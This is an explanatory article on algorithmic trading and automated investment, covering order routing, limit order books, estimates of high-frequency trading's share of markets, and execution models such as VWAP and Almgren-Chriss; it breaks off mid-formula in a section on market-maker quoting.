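# Algorithmic trading and automated investment: how capital is already delegated to machines

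## What it means to let a machine manage or trade money

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least some of an order's timing, price, size or venue. Automated investment is a looser term for funds and services in which a program, following rules that people wrote, chooses what to hold for a client. Banks, pension funds, hedge funds and private savers use both every day, in shares, bonds, currencies, futures and cryptocurrencies. Together they are probably the longest record of people handing capital to machines. That record matters more now that some people want to hand accounts to AI agents, which are systems built on a general AI model that plan and act through tools with little step-by-step instruction.

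"Letting a machine trade" can mean delegating very different amounts of the work. A program that splits a pension fund's order into small pieces doesn't choose which company's shares the fund buys, while one that picks a whole portfolio may never send an order to a market itself. Following a single purchase from start to finish makes it easier to see which jobs people do and which machines do.

### One purchase, from decision to ownership

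Suppose an investor decides to buy 250 shares of a company whose price is about $10. She places the order through the app of her broker, a firm that trades on customers' behalf. The broker then chooses where to send the order. *Executing an Order*, a guide for investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, explains that such apps don't connect investors directly to the stock market, although many people think they do.

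A broker can fill an investor's order to buy shares in several ways. It can send the order to an exchange, a marketplace where orders from many buyers and sellers meet, or to an electronic communications network, which automatically matches buy and sell orders at specified prices. It can also send the order to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell a share at publicly quoted prices, using its own money. Or the broker can sell the investor shares it already owns.

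Some market makers pay brokers to send them orders, "perhaps a penny or more per share" according to the SEC. This practice is called payment for order flow. The Congressional Research Service's *Payment for Order Flow (PFOF) and Broker-Dealer Regulation* (2024) lists conflicts of interest among the problems it may raise, since the broker earns money from one destination and not from another. The broker still has a legal duty of "best execution", which requires it to periodically compare the terms that different destinations offer and seek the best that is reasonably available.

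Say the broker picks an exchange. There the order meets the limit order book, the running list of every unfilled order to buy or sell that share. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) repeats a 2009 estimate that more than half of the world's financial markets use such books. Here is a very small one:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | $10.03 | 500 |
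| Offer to sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Offer to sell | $10.01 | 100 |
| Bid to buy | $9.99 | 300 |
| Bid to buy | $9.98 | 400 |
| Bid to buy | $9.97 | 600 |

The highest bid is $9.99 and the lowest offer, or ask, is $10.01. The two-cent gap is the spread, and the halfway point, $10.00, is the mid-price. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) calls the number of shares waiting at each price the book's depth.

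If the investor sends a market order, which trades at once at the best prices available, she buys 100 shares at $10.01 and then 150 of the 200 offered at $10.02. She pays $2,504, or just under $10.02 a share, because the $10.01 price on her screen applied to only 100 shares. Her purchase raises the lowest offer to $10.02 and the mid-price by half a cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

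She could have sent a limit order, which sets the worst price she will accept. A limit order to buy at $9.99 would join the queue behind the 300 shares already there, because most exchanges rank orders by price and then by time of arrival. If her order traded, she would save more than two cents a share, but the price might rise first and she might never get her shares. Traders can cancel waiting orders at any time before they trade, so the shares displayed at a price may be gone before another order reaches them.

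Many of the orders waiting in a modern order book come from market makers. One firm might bid $9.99 and offer at $10.01, hoping to buy from one trader, sell to another and keep the two-cent difference. Traders say such a firm provides liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much.

If the broker had sent the order to a market maker that pays for order flow, also called a wholesaler, the market maker would have taken the other side itself and the order would never have reached the book. It might have sold her all 250 shares at $10.009, a tenth of a cent better than the quoted offer and $1.75 cheaper in total than her trip through the book. The SEC calls this "price improvement" and describes it in its guide as an opportunity, not a guarantee.

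Wherever the trade happens, at this point she has only a contract. Computers pass the details to a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller. In US shares this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), part of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC). DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade* explains that NSCC confirms the terms with both firms and takes on the duty to complete the trade if either cannot. It then works out what each firm owes overall and instructs a sister company, the Depository Trust Company, to move the shares electronically from the seller's firm to the buyer's, while the firms' banks move the money. According to *Understanding Settlement Cycles* from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, this final step, settlement, has come one business day after the trade since May 2024, so shares she buys on Tuesday arrive on Wednesday.

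DTCC handles virtually all trades between brokers in US shares, as it states in *Equities Clearing*. This lets it cancel brokers' obligations against each other. If a broker's customers bought 250 shares of a company and sold 200 on the same day, the broker needs to receive only 50. Clearing houses also require traders to post margin, which is collateral against possible losses. This limits how much a firm can trade, whatever its programs do.

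Computers did nearly all of the work after the investor pressed the button, but she made every investment decision herself, including which company, how many shares, and when. Regulators draw the line in a similar place. The handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines *algorithmic trading* as trading in which a program determines features of the order, such as whether to start it, its timing, its price or its quantity, with "limited or no human intervention". The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue. Her side of the trade was therefore not algorithmic trading in the regulators' sense, but the market maker's side almost certainly was.

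### From program trading to electronic markets

People used to do most of these jobs by hand, and computers took them over one at a time, starting with sending orders. In the 1980s large investors took up program trading, in which a computer sends orders for a basket of shares, usually fifteen or more, when preset conditions hold. A fund that received new money could buy everything on its list at once. Other investors used program trading for index arbitrage. When a contract on a share index cost more than the shares in that index, a program sold the contract and bought the shares.

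A related technique, portfolio insurance, sold index futures by rule as the market fell. Many people blamed it for part of the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 23% in a day. Even then, the programs mostly sent orders to people. On the New York Stock Exchange, a "specialist" on the floor oversaw trading in each share and brought buyers and sellers together.

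Computers then took over matching buy and sell orders. Island, an electronic network launched in 1996 by two veterans of the brokerage Datek, paired orders by computer while an older rival, Instinet, still used human traders for some of that work. Over the following years automated order books replaced most floor and telephone trading in shares. The SEC meanwhile encouraged venues to compete for trading in each share, which spread trading in a single company across many places. Virtu Financial, a large electronic market maker, says in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that its trading venues include seventeen SEC-registered exchanges and more than 150 private pools.

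Speed became valuable when trading spread across many venues. A firm offering the same share on a dozen venues has to update the other eleven offers as soon as one trades, or someone faster will buy at the old price. No person can react that quickly, so the specialists were largely replaced by firms whose programs can.

### Four kinds of system

Automated systems now come in four main kinds. For each, it is useful to ask what the program decides and whose money it uses.

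An **execution algorithm** carries out a decision that someone else has already made. Suppose a pension fund's manager wants 50,000 shares of the company above, and the book has 800 on offer. Sending the whole order at once would buy all of those at rising prices and reveal a large buyer to everyone else. So the manager gives the full order, called the parent order, to a program that sends small child orders over hours or days. The staff of the SEC (2014), reviewing research on fast trading, described these programs as slicing up orders that are too large to execute all at once "without excessive price impact". The program decides when to trade, how much at a time and often where, but not what to buy. The firm that runs it usually acts as the client's agent and earns a commission, so if the price rises while the program is buying, the pension fund pays the difference.

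A **high-frequency market maker** trades for itself. High-frequency trading (HFT) is very fast algorithmic trading with many orders, short holding times and small positions at the end of the day. The FCA defines a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* as one that has infrastructure built to cut delay, such as computers placed next to the exchange's; a system that starts and routes individual orders without human involvement; and a high rate of messages during the day. Some HFT firms pursue other strategies, but market making matters most to everyone else because their orders trade against the market maker's.

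Virtu Financial says it makes money by "buying and selling large volumes" of securities and earning small spreads, and that its profit on any one trade is not significant. A simple order-book example shows why the volume has to be large. Buying 100 shares at $9.99 and selling them at $10.01 earns $2 before costs. If the price drops to $9.90 before the firm can sell, it loses $9, which takes more than four profitable round trips to earn back. People at the firm write the code, choose the markets and set the limits, but they don't approve individual quotes.

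People still disagree about whether the public gains from high-frequency trading (HFT). The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* reports supporters' argument that HFT is the latest stage in a long history of market making and that it has narrowed spreads. Critics object to a two-tier market in which some firms pay for faster data and a place beside the exchange's servers. Both sides can be right, since a small investor may pay a narrower spread than she did thirty years ago and still trade against someone who sees prices before she does.

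A **systematic fund**, or quantitative fund, uses rules or models to choose its holdings. A simple example is trend following, which means buying futures in markets that have risen over the past year and selling futures in those that have fallen. Most of the money belongs to the fund's investors, who take the gains and losses and pay fees. People design the models, pick the data, set risk limits and may step in to shrink or stop a trade. The fund may hold a position for minutes or for many months, so a wholly systematic fund can still trade slowly. To change a position, it often sends the order to an execution algorithm, either its own or a broker's.

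A **robo-adviser** is a service that uses a program to allocate and rebalance a client's savings, usually in index funds. Someone who answers a questionnaire about age, goals and tolerance for losses might be given 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. If she puts in $10,000 and the shares then rise by a fifth while the bonds stay flat, she holds $7,200 of shares and $4,000 of bonds, which is about 64% in shares. The program sells $480 of shares and buys bonds to get back to 60%. It does this without making a forecast, and it spares clients a chore that many people know they should do but don't.

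Index funds are a borderline case of letting a machine manage money. An index fund holds the members of a published index, such as 500 large American companies, in the same proportions as the index. Because it follows a rule for every holding, it is as systematic as any quantitative fund, and some definitions of systematic trading include it. Few people call it algorithmic, partly because its rule is public and not designed to beat the market. It also needs little trading, because when a company in the index doubles in value, the fund's stake doubles too and the proportions stay right without an order. Human judgement also plays a part, since a committee at the index provider picks the members of the S&P 500. Whichever label is used, any total for "money that machines run" depends heavily on whether it includes index funds.

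### Volume, assets and capital at risk

Claims about how much of the market computers "control" tend to mix up three amounts.

The first is volume, the value of what a system buys and sells over some period. A market maker that buys 100 shares at $9.99 and sells them at $10.01 a thousand times in a day trades 200,000 shares, worth $2 million. It may never own more than 100 shares, about $1,000, and it manages nobody's savings.

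Assets under management are the market value of the money that a manager or program invests for others. A robo-adviser with $2 million of client savings might trade only a few thousand dollars in a month. It trades far less than the market maker but has a much larger effect on people's retirements.

A trading firm's own capital is the money it can lose before it fails. For market makers, this is small compared with what they trade. Optiver, a global market maker, ended 2025 with total equity of €5.490 billion, having earned €4.556 billion of net trading income that year. Virtu, which makes markets in more than 25,000 securities, reports a "100% return on invested capital" for 2025. The figure is $2,145 million of adjusted net trading income divided by average invested capital, which implies capital of roughly $2.1 billion. Virtu did not quite double its money, because that income is counted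 after costs such as exchange fees and interest but before staff pay. It also includes commissions from Virtu's execution business, where the positions belong to clients.

Across the whole market, too, far less money changes hands than is traded. On an average day in 2020, DTCC reduced $1.77 trillion of trades to just under $38 billion of payments, about 2% of the total.

A fund's assets and trading volume don't show its leverage, which is the size of its positions relative to its investors' money. A fund with $100 million from investors can hold futures with a notional value of $300 million. Notional value is the full market value of a position, regardless of how much cash the trader put up. If those futures fall 10%, the fund loses $30 million, or 30% of its investors' money.

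Different people also bear the risk on the three amounts. Losses from a wrong model fall on the investors in a systematic fund and on the owners of a market maker. An execution algorithm should put none of its operator's capital at risk, since the shares go to the client. But if it malfunctions and buys shares that no client ordered, the operator owns them. In 2012 a fault of this kind brought Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, close to collapse within an hour.

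## How much trading and how much money automated systems direct

No US agency regularly publishes a count of the share trades that computers make. The public record of a trade gives its time, price and size, but not the buyer or seller. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem, that public data don't separate high-frequency trading (HFT) firms from other traders. Every published estimate of how much trading computers do therefore comes from a special set of records, a survey or a guess, and the estimates disagree largely because their compilers counted different things.

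### Why the estimates disagree

One of the few direct records covers 120 stocks on Nasdaq, a large US exchange, in 2009, and shows whether each party to every trade was an HFT firm. On average, HFT firms took liquidity in 33.1% of a stock's daily volume, meaning that they traded against an order already waiting in the book. They supplied the waiting order in 25.0%. These figures add up to 58.1%, but the sum counts trades between two HFT firms twice, so the share of volume with an HFT firm on at least one side is between 33.1% and 58.1%. If buyers and sellers are counted separately, HFT firms make up about 29% of all sides, the average of the two figures. The same records can therefore give an HFT share of a quarter, 29%, a third or something higher, depending on the measure.

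Combining the two roles also hides their opposite relationships with spreads, which affect other investors. Ibikunle and colleagues trained a model on the Nasdaq records to recognise HFT from 24 public measures, such as volume and depth, and then applied it to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. A typical (one standard deviation) rise in liquidity-supplying HFT was associated with 28% lower spreads, and the same rise in liquidity-taking HFT with 38% higher spreads. The researchers don't present these as clean causal effects, but the pattern helps to explain why supporters and critics of HFT can both find evidence for their views. A similar model trained on Paris data from 2009 predicted HFT there in 2017 as well as it did in 2010, which suggests that such models can stay accurate for years. The US estimates still rest on a 2009 sample, however.

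The best-known estimate of high-frequency trading (HFT) in Europe depends on how HFT is defined. In 2014 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published the first EU-wide study, which covered 100 stocks in nine countries in May 2013. HFT made up 24% to 43% of the value traded, according to *ESMA* (2014), a summary by the law firm CMS. The low figure counted trading by firms whose main business was HFT. The high figure counted any orders that lasted only a very short time, so it also included fast trading by banks and brokers.

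HFT's share can also be measured by orders, which gives a third figure. WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report* puts HFT at 22% of value traded, slightly below the other summary's low figure, but at around 60% of orders. HFT firms constantly cancel and replace their quotes, so most of their orders never trade. Quoting the order figure as HFT's share of "the market" therefore overstates its share of value traded nearly threefold.

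Who applies the label also matters. In the Paris records behind *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026), the French regulator decides which traders count as HFT. Traders declare only whom each order is for, such as their own firm or a client. On the Chicago futures exchanges, the sender of an order marks it as manual or automated. This self-reporting covers the whole market with little effort, but it depends on thousands of firms interpreting the instruction the same way.

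The largest source of confusion is probably the difference between executing a trade and deciding to make it. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. equity market trends 2025* reports that buy-side traders, who work for funds and other investors, run nearly 40% of their flow through algorithms, based on interviews with 253 of them in North America between January and June 2025. Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data* suggests heavier use by hedge funds, with about 63% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the magazine The TRADE using algorithms for more than half of the value they traded. The most popular type, used by 74%, was VWAP, which tries to match the day's volume-weighted average price for a share that someone or something else has already chosen. When a pension fund's execution algorithm buys from a market maker's program, both sides of the trade are algorithmic, even if a committee made the decision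 to buy.

### Shares by market

The most complete data are for futures, but they are old. Haynes and Roberts, who worked for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, used every transaction on the exchanges of the Chicago-based CME Group in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2019). They count both execution algorithms and high-frequency traders as automated. From the two years ending October 2016 to the two years ending October 2018, the automated share rose in every major product group, most sharply in metals, from 54.1% to 67.6%.

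Some trading within those groups was less automated than the averages suggest. In S&P 500 futures, programs accounted for 77% of the volume in ordinary trades but only 32% in spread trades, which pair two contracts, for example to move a position from one expiry date to the next. In one large contract on the Nasdaq 100 index, the automated share fell while total volume grew from 134 million to 176 million contracts.

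Far better data exist on the size of the foreign exchange market than on how much of its trading is automated. Trading reached $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025, according to *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. That figure counts a trade between two dealers only once, even if both report it. According to the BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025), 59% of trading was electronic, almost the same as three years earlier. That category includes trades in which a person clicks on a price on a screen. Because algorithms almost always place orders electronically, 59% is better read as a rough ceiling on algorithmic execution than as an estimate of it. Some large investors are well below that ceiling. Cocksedge quotes a currency trader at the fund manager T. Rowe Price who puts his firm's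 use of algorithms at 10–20% of volume in any given month.

The closest thing to an official figure for US government bonds comes from a 2015 joint report by the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the market regulators. It found that principal trading firms, which trade only their own money and mostly by program, did more than half of the volume on the electronic platforms where dealers trade with one another. Their share of the whole market was lower, because much of the trading in Treasury bonds takes place directly between dealers and their customers.

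Business Standard's *Trading with machine* cites National Stock Exchange data showing that algorithms did about 54% of Indian share trading by value by the end of February 2025. People did most of this trading until the financial year 2023–24, but algorithms had taken over most Indian derivatives trading years earlier.

The current evidence is weakest for US shares, the market people ask about most. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts HFT at "just over half" of volume but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. It also presents ESMA's 2013 range for Europe, 24–43%, as if it were current.

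| Market | Share | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | Just over half | HFT, method not given | Undated | WatersTechnology |
| US shares, 120 Nasdaq stocks | 33.1% taking liquidity, 25.0% supplying it | HFT firms; the two figures overlap | 2009 | Ibikunle and colleagues |
| European shares, 100 stocks | 24–43% by value | HFT, by firm or by speed of orders | May 2013 | ESMA study, in CMS |
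| US currency futures | 84.4% | All automated orders | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Haynes and Roberts |
| US share-index futures | 73.7% | All automated orders | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Haynes and Roberts |
| US interest-rate futures | 71.2% | All automated orders | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Haynes and Roberts |
| US metals futures | 67.6% | All automated orders | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Haynes and Roberts |
| US energy futures | 66.5% | All automated orders | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Haynes and Roberts |
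| US farm futures | 55.5% | All automated orders | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Haynes and Roberts |
| Foreign exchange, worldwide | At most about 59% | All electronic trading | April 2025 | BIS |
| US government bonds | More than half | Principal trading firms, on dealers' electronic platforms only | 2014 | Joint official report |
| Indian shares | About 54% by value | All algorithmic trades | February 2025 | Business Standard |

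The figures in the second column don't give a fair ranking of these markets, because the third column changes from row to row. "About half" is a fair summary of HFT's share of US stock trading, but it is a working guess. The share of US volume in which a program placed at least one side's order must be much higher, and may be close to 100%, since brokers, funds and market makers all use programs to send orders.

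### Where "60 to 73 percent" comes from

Many articles state that algorithms do 60 to 73% of US share trading, but they credit the figure to different sources. Cocksedge attributes it to "a 2022 BIS Triennial Survey" with estimates from JP Morgan and Bloomberg. The BIS's *Triennial Central Bank Survey* is an unlikely source, because it measures turnover in currencies and in derivatives traded outside exchanges. Stewart, in *algorithmic and high frequency trading*, credits FINRA and presents the figure as current in 2026, but the article also quotes Gary Gensler as chairman of the SEC alongside a report of April 2026, more than a year after he left the job. Kaufman, in *Why 70% of trades aren't human anymore*, a trading newsletter, widens the range to 50–73% and calls it "SEC reporting". He may be referring to 2010, when the SEC repeated other people's estimates that high-frequency trading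 was typically half of volume or more.

The figure is much older than any of these articles. The banking commentator Chris Skinner was already disputing it in July 2010. Wikipedia credited the consultancy Aite Group with the claim that HFT firms did 73% of US share volume in 2009, but Skinner (2010), in *More Banking Statistics*, thought this was wrong and preferred about 60%, from Reuters, or 61%, from another consultancy, TABB Group. The familiar range probably combines these rival estimates for a single year. It originally described high-frequency firms, but Cocksedge applies it to all algorithmic trading. Some versions give the figure as 73% of orders instead of volume, and ESMA's results show that the two shares can differ widely.

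The range traces back to consultancies, and no primary source with a published sample and method has come to light, so it is not evidence about today's market. It may have been roughly right in 2009, but the Nasdaq records from that year fit it only if HFT firms rarely traded with each other, and even then they reach only its lower end.

### The largest market makers

Citadel Securities, a US market maker separate from the hedge fund Citadel, says it is the largest. Its president, Jim Esposito, writes in *From the desk of Jim Esposito* that it executes "nearly 25%" of daily US share volume and more than 35% of the volume from private individuals. It has about 1,800 staff. According to other figures in circulation, Hudson River Trading's share was above 15% in 2021, and that of the smaller GTS is 3–5%. Jane Street and Virtu Financial are also among the biggest.

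These figures can't be added up to find automated systems' share of trading, because each trade has two sides. If every firm counts all the volume it touches, a trade between Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading appears in both firms' totals, and the shares of all traders add up to 200%. The claims also date from different years, and no outside body audits them.

Data from two rival exchange operators, Cboe and MEMX, offer a partial check. Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) reports that 50.6% of US share volume traded off exchanges in 2025, the first year in which that share passed half. Dealers trading directly accounted for 81.3% of off-exchange volume, or about 41% of all volume. MEMX's *Retail Trading Insights* also gives 41% for June 2025, with 34% from wholesalers, the market makers that fill retail orders, and 7% from others. The wholesalers' share had been 27%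 in January 2024. By March 2026 some trading had moved back to exchanges, and Virtu (2026) put the off-exchange share at 46.6%.

A handful of firms, using programs, take the other side of roughly a third of US trading, but ordinary people make many of the decisions behind those trades. MEMX estimates that retail investors account for 30–37% of daily volume. Investment Executive reports that a rating agency, using disclosures from 14 large US brokers, found payment for order flow in 27% of US share volume in 2025. The share of trading handled by machines can therefore grow because more people are placing orders on their phones.

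### Money that programs manage

Assets are harder to add up than trades, and there is no official total for money run by rules or models. The amounts in this passage are round figures from funds and data firms, and they are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

All hedge funds together held about $5 trillion at the end of 2025. Data firms usually sort them by what they trade, so systematic funds are spread across several categories. The easiest group to isolate is managed futures, which includes most trend followers and held something over $300 billion. Among managers that pick shares by model, AQR ran more than $150 billion in 2025. Dimensional Fund Advisors, which uses rules to tilt its funds towards small and cheap companies, ran more than $700 billion. Dimensional can be classed as a quantitative manager or as something closer to an index fund manager, and the choice changes any total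 for quantitative equity by hundreds of billions of dollars.

Robo-advisers are small by comparison. The two best-known independent American services are Wealthfront and Betterment. Wealthfront reported $88.2 billion in customer assets in July 2025 as it prepared to go public, but more than half was in cash accounts, which have no portfolio to rebalance. Betterment had about $65 billion. Vanguard and Charles Schwab also run large services, some of which combine software with human advisers, so a wider definition gives a total several times larger.

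US index mutual funds and exchange-traded funds held more than $15 trillion in 2025, far more than the narrower items above, which total about $1.3 trillion. That smaller total counts some money twice, because AQR also runs managed futures, and it leaves out many quantitative managers. Even a complete total would probably be far smaller than the index funds' holdings. Anyone who says that machines manage "most" invested money is almost certainly counting index funds. These totals don't measure how much of the money depends on machine learning.

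### Turning a share of volume into money

Converting a share of trading volume into dollars requires the value of a day's trading, and two reputable sources differ on that value by about a quarter. Cboe puts the 2025 average for US shares at $1.1 trillion a day, while *US Securities Volumes*, from the brokerage Rosenblatt, puts it at $824 billion. Both report about 17.6 billion shares traded a day, growth of 44.6%, and an off-exchange share of 50.6%.

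Cboe and Rosenblatt seem to count the same trades but value them differently. Cboe's total implies an average price of about $62 a share, and Rosenblatt's about $47. Neither firm explains the gap. Rosenblatt labels its December figures "regular hours", so its dollar total may leave out trading before the market opens and after it closes. That could hardly explain the whole gap, because early and late trading made up only 9% of shares in December. Those shares would have to cost more than three times as much as the rest to account for the missing quarter of the value. The cause is unclear, so it makes sense to work the example with both totals.

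A market maker with 25% of volume, about the share Citadel Securities claims, would trade $275 billion a day based on Cboe's total or $206 billion based on Rosenblatt's. Over 250 trading days, the larger figure adds up to about $69 trillion, roughly the value of all listed American companies. That is the value of the firm's trades, not the amount of money it has to invest.

The amount of money the firm needs to do this depends on how long it holds each share. About half of its trading is buying, so using Cboe's total, it buys about $137 billion of shares a day, or $350 million a minute over the 390-minute regular session. If it sells each share one minute after buying it, it owns $350 million of shares on average. If it holds each share for ten minutes, it owns $3.5 billion. Using Rosenblatt's total, the two amounts are about $260 million and $2.6 billion.

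The one-minute assumption has some support. Haynes and Roberts found that large automated futures traders often closed half of their volume within a minute of opening it, while manual traders held positions for much longer. Real market makers also keep some positions overnight, hedge them with futures and options, and borrow, so the calculation does not estimate what Citadel Securities actually owns. But it does show that a firm with a few billion dollars of its own could handle a quarter of the market's volume. Optiver, with €5.49 billion of equity, and Virtu, with roughly $2.1 billion of capital, are on that scale.

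By comparison, an index fund that holds $1 trillion of shares and replaces 3% of them each year buys $30 billion of shares a year. The market maker in the example trades that much in under an hour and a half. The fund's manager votes the fund's holdings at company meetings, and its clients gain or lose $10 billion whenever prices move by 1%. The market maker loses $3.5 million if prices move by 1% against it while it holds $350 million.

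## How a trading system gets from a signal to an order

Systematic funds, execution algorithms, market makers and robo-advisers calculate their orders differently, and several of them can take part in a single trade. For example, a fund's model produces a decision to sell a stock, an execution algorithm carries out the sale, and a market maker's program buys some of the shares.

### From forecast to trade list

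A systematic fund starts with a forecast, often called a signal, of the return on each asset it may hold. The forecast can come from a simple rule, such as trend following, or from a machine-learning model. The fund also needs a risk model, which estimates how much each price varies and how closely prices move together. Many firms buy their risk models from suppliers such as MSCI, according to *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* (2017).

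An optimiser then converts the forecasts and risk estimates into portfolio weights, the fraction of the fund's value to hold in each asset. Most funds that do this use some version of a method that Harry Markowitz published in 1952. Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, call it the dominant quantitative method in practice. In one common form, the program finds the weights w that

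maximise μᵀw − γ wᵀΣw

Here μᵀw is the portfolio's forecast return and wᵀΣw is its variance, the square of its volatility. A person has to choose γ, which sets how much return the fund will give up to avoid risk. Boyd and colleagues prefer to have the manager set a maximum volatility instead, such as 8% a year, because it is easier to interpret.

A simple example shows how sensitive the optimiser is to small changes in the forecasts. Suppose a fund has $50 million, half in share A and half in share B. The two companies are similar, so each share has a volatility of 30% a year and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. If the forecast return is 6% for A and 5% for B, and γ is 1, the optimiser puts 78% of the fund in A and 22% in B. If the forecast for A rises to 7%, it puts 106% in A, which the fund pays for partly by selling borrowed shares of B. Nobody can forecast a share's return to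 anywhere near one percentage point, yet a change of that size moves more than a quarter of the fund.

Critics say the method in effect maximises estimation error. Boyd and colleagues accept this for naive versions but argue that a few extra limits largely fix the problem. A manager might cap any one holding at 15% of the fund, cap leverage, or forbid trades larger than 5% of a share's expected volume. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) also caps how much any position may change in one trade, and gives the example of holding crypto at no more than a few percent however good its forecast looks. Such limits make the model look worse on the past data used to build it, but well-chosen ones improve its results on new data. A manager can also use them to impose her own opinion, for instance by requiring the fund to own a certain share.

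The output is a trade list, which is the new weights minus the old ones. Without limits, the toy fund would sell $13.9 million of B and buy the same amount of A. If its managers have capped turnover at 10% of the fund per rebalance, it sells only $5 million of B, which is 100,000 shares at $50 each. The capped order would be the same with the 7% forecast for A, because the cap sets the order's size and the model determines only which share to sell.

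### Slicing a 100,000-share order

The fund's trading desk now sends a broker a parent order to sell 100,000 shares of B. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) examined 2.3 million such orders from 961 institutions between 2012 and 2016. The client fixes the stock, whether to buy or sell, the quantity, and the start and end times, and can also set a worst acceptable price and a maximum share of market volume. The client also picks the algorithm, which makes the remaining decisions about how to trade the order.

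The simplest algorithm slices by the clock, which means selling about 256 shares in each of the 390 minutes of the trading day. A volume-weighted (VWAP) algorithm gives each period the same fraction of the order as that period's usual fraction of the day's trading:

shares to sell in a period = order size × usual volume in the period ÷ usual volume in the day

Suppose 5 million shares of the stock normally trade each day, including 600,000 in the first half-hour and 200,000 in a half-hour around lunch. The program sells 12,000 shares in the first period and 4,000 in the second, keeping its share of trading to about 2%. This works within a day because volume follows a fairly predictable U shape, high near the open and the close. *An Optimal Control Strategy for Execution of Large Stock Orders Using LSTMs* (2023) proves that this schedule is optimal if volume is known in advance, under mild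 assumptions about prices.

*Volume Weighted Average Price Optimal Execution* (Busseti and Boyd, 2015) emphasises that brokers don't know the day's volume in advance. A percentage-of-volume algorithm deals with this by selling a set percentage, say 2%, of whatever trades. If news doubles the lunchtime volume, it sells 8,000 shares instead of 4,000, but on a quiet day it may finish with shares unsold.

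A VWAP algorithm can also match the day's average price exactly and still leave the fund with a poor result. If B falls steadily all day, that average is well below the price when the model produced the decision to sell. Traders call the gap between the order's value at that earlier price and the money received the implementation shortfall. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) sets out the standard model for managing it.

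Their seller faces a trade-off. Selling fast pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves more shares exposed to random price moves. The model picks the schedule that minimises

E + λV

where E is the expected shortfall in dollars, V is its variance, and λ is the seller's aversion to risk. With λ at one millionth, a standard deviation of $1,000 counts as much as $1 of certain cost, and one of $100,000 counts as much as $10,000. The solution for the number of shares still unsold at time t is

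x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) ÷ sinh(κT)

X is the size of the order, T is the deadline, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, a function that grows almost exponentially. The speed κ is roughly √(λσ²/η), where λ is the seller's aversion to risk, σ is the share's volatility, and η measures how much the price falls when selling speeds up. A larger λ or σ increases κ and concentrates the selling at the start, while a larger η spreads the selling out.

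Almgren and Chriss's test case fits share B, with a price of $50, volatility of 30% a year, a bid-ask spread of 12.5 cents and a volume of 5 million shares a day. They assume that selling 1% of the daily volume in a day lowers the price received by one full spread. They allow five days, sell once a day, and set λ at one millionth, which makes κ about 0.607 a day. For 100,000 shares, the middle column below shows the formula's results, and the other columns show the two extremes.

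| | Equal slices | Almgren-Chriss schedule | All on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 20,000 | 45,800 | 100,000 |
| Day 2 | 20,000 | 25,200 | 0 |
| Day 3 | 20,000 | 14,200 | 0 |
| Day 4 | 20,000 | 8,600 | 0 |
| Day 5 | 20,000 | 6,200 | 0 |
| Expected cost (E) | $12,250 | $14,740 | $31,250 |
| Standard deviation of cost | $104,000 | $60,000 | None |
| E + λV | $23,080 | $18,380 | $31,250 |

On a $5 million sale, the fund pays about $2,500 more than it would with equal slices, and this removes over 40% of the uncertainty. The last column shows zero only because the model assumes that each day's sale happens before the price can move.

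With a month instead of a week, the program would still sell about 45,500 shares on the first day. The result depends much more on λ, which describes how the seller feels about risk and so can't be estimated from market data. The size of the order doesn't affect the proportions either, so a million shares would be sold in the same proportions. Almgren and Chriss concede that this is unrealistic for large orders and suggest assuming a higher trading cost for them. Real orders are usually quicker than the test case. The average parent order in Beason and Wahal's study took 84 minutes and made up 4.8% of the volume in that time.

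If price moves are unpredictable, recalculating halfway through gives the same remaining schedule, so the whole schedule can be set before trading starts. Later models adapt more during trading. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Execution via a Conditional Value-at-Risk Objective* (2022) describes a 2007 result that speeding up when the price has moved in the trader's favour beats any fixed schedule on the same measure of cost and variance. Some researchers have also added reinforcement learning.

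A schedule gives only the amount to sell in each period, so the program must split that amount into child orders, each with its own price, lifetime and venue. In Beason and Wahal's data, each parent order produced about 130 child orders, fewer than 0.4% of which were market orders. Most were limit orders, often passive ones that waited for a buyer to accept their price. Passive orders still had a cost, because quotes had moved by 0.84 hundredths of a percent ten seconds after an algorithm placed one, compared with 2.03 for an aggressive order. Standard models such as Almgren and Chriss's leave out the cost of orders that never trade.

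### Quotes that move with inventory

A market maker's program may buy some of the fund's 100,000 shares, and their price may then fall before it can resell them. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, worked out how to set quotes with this risk in mind. Their program first calculates a reservation price, the value of a share to a firm with its current holdings:

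reservation price = mid-price − q × γ × σ² × time left in the session

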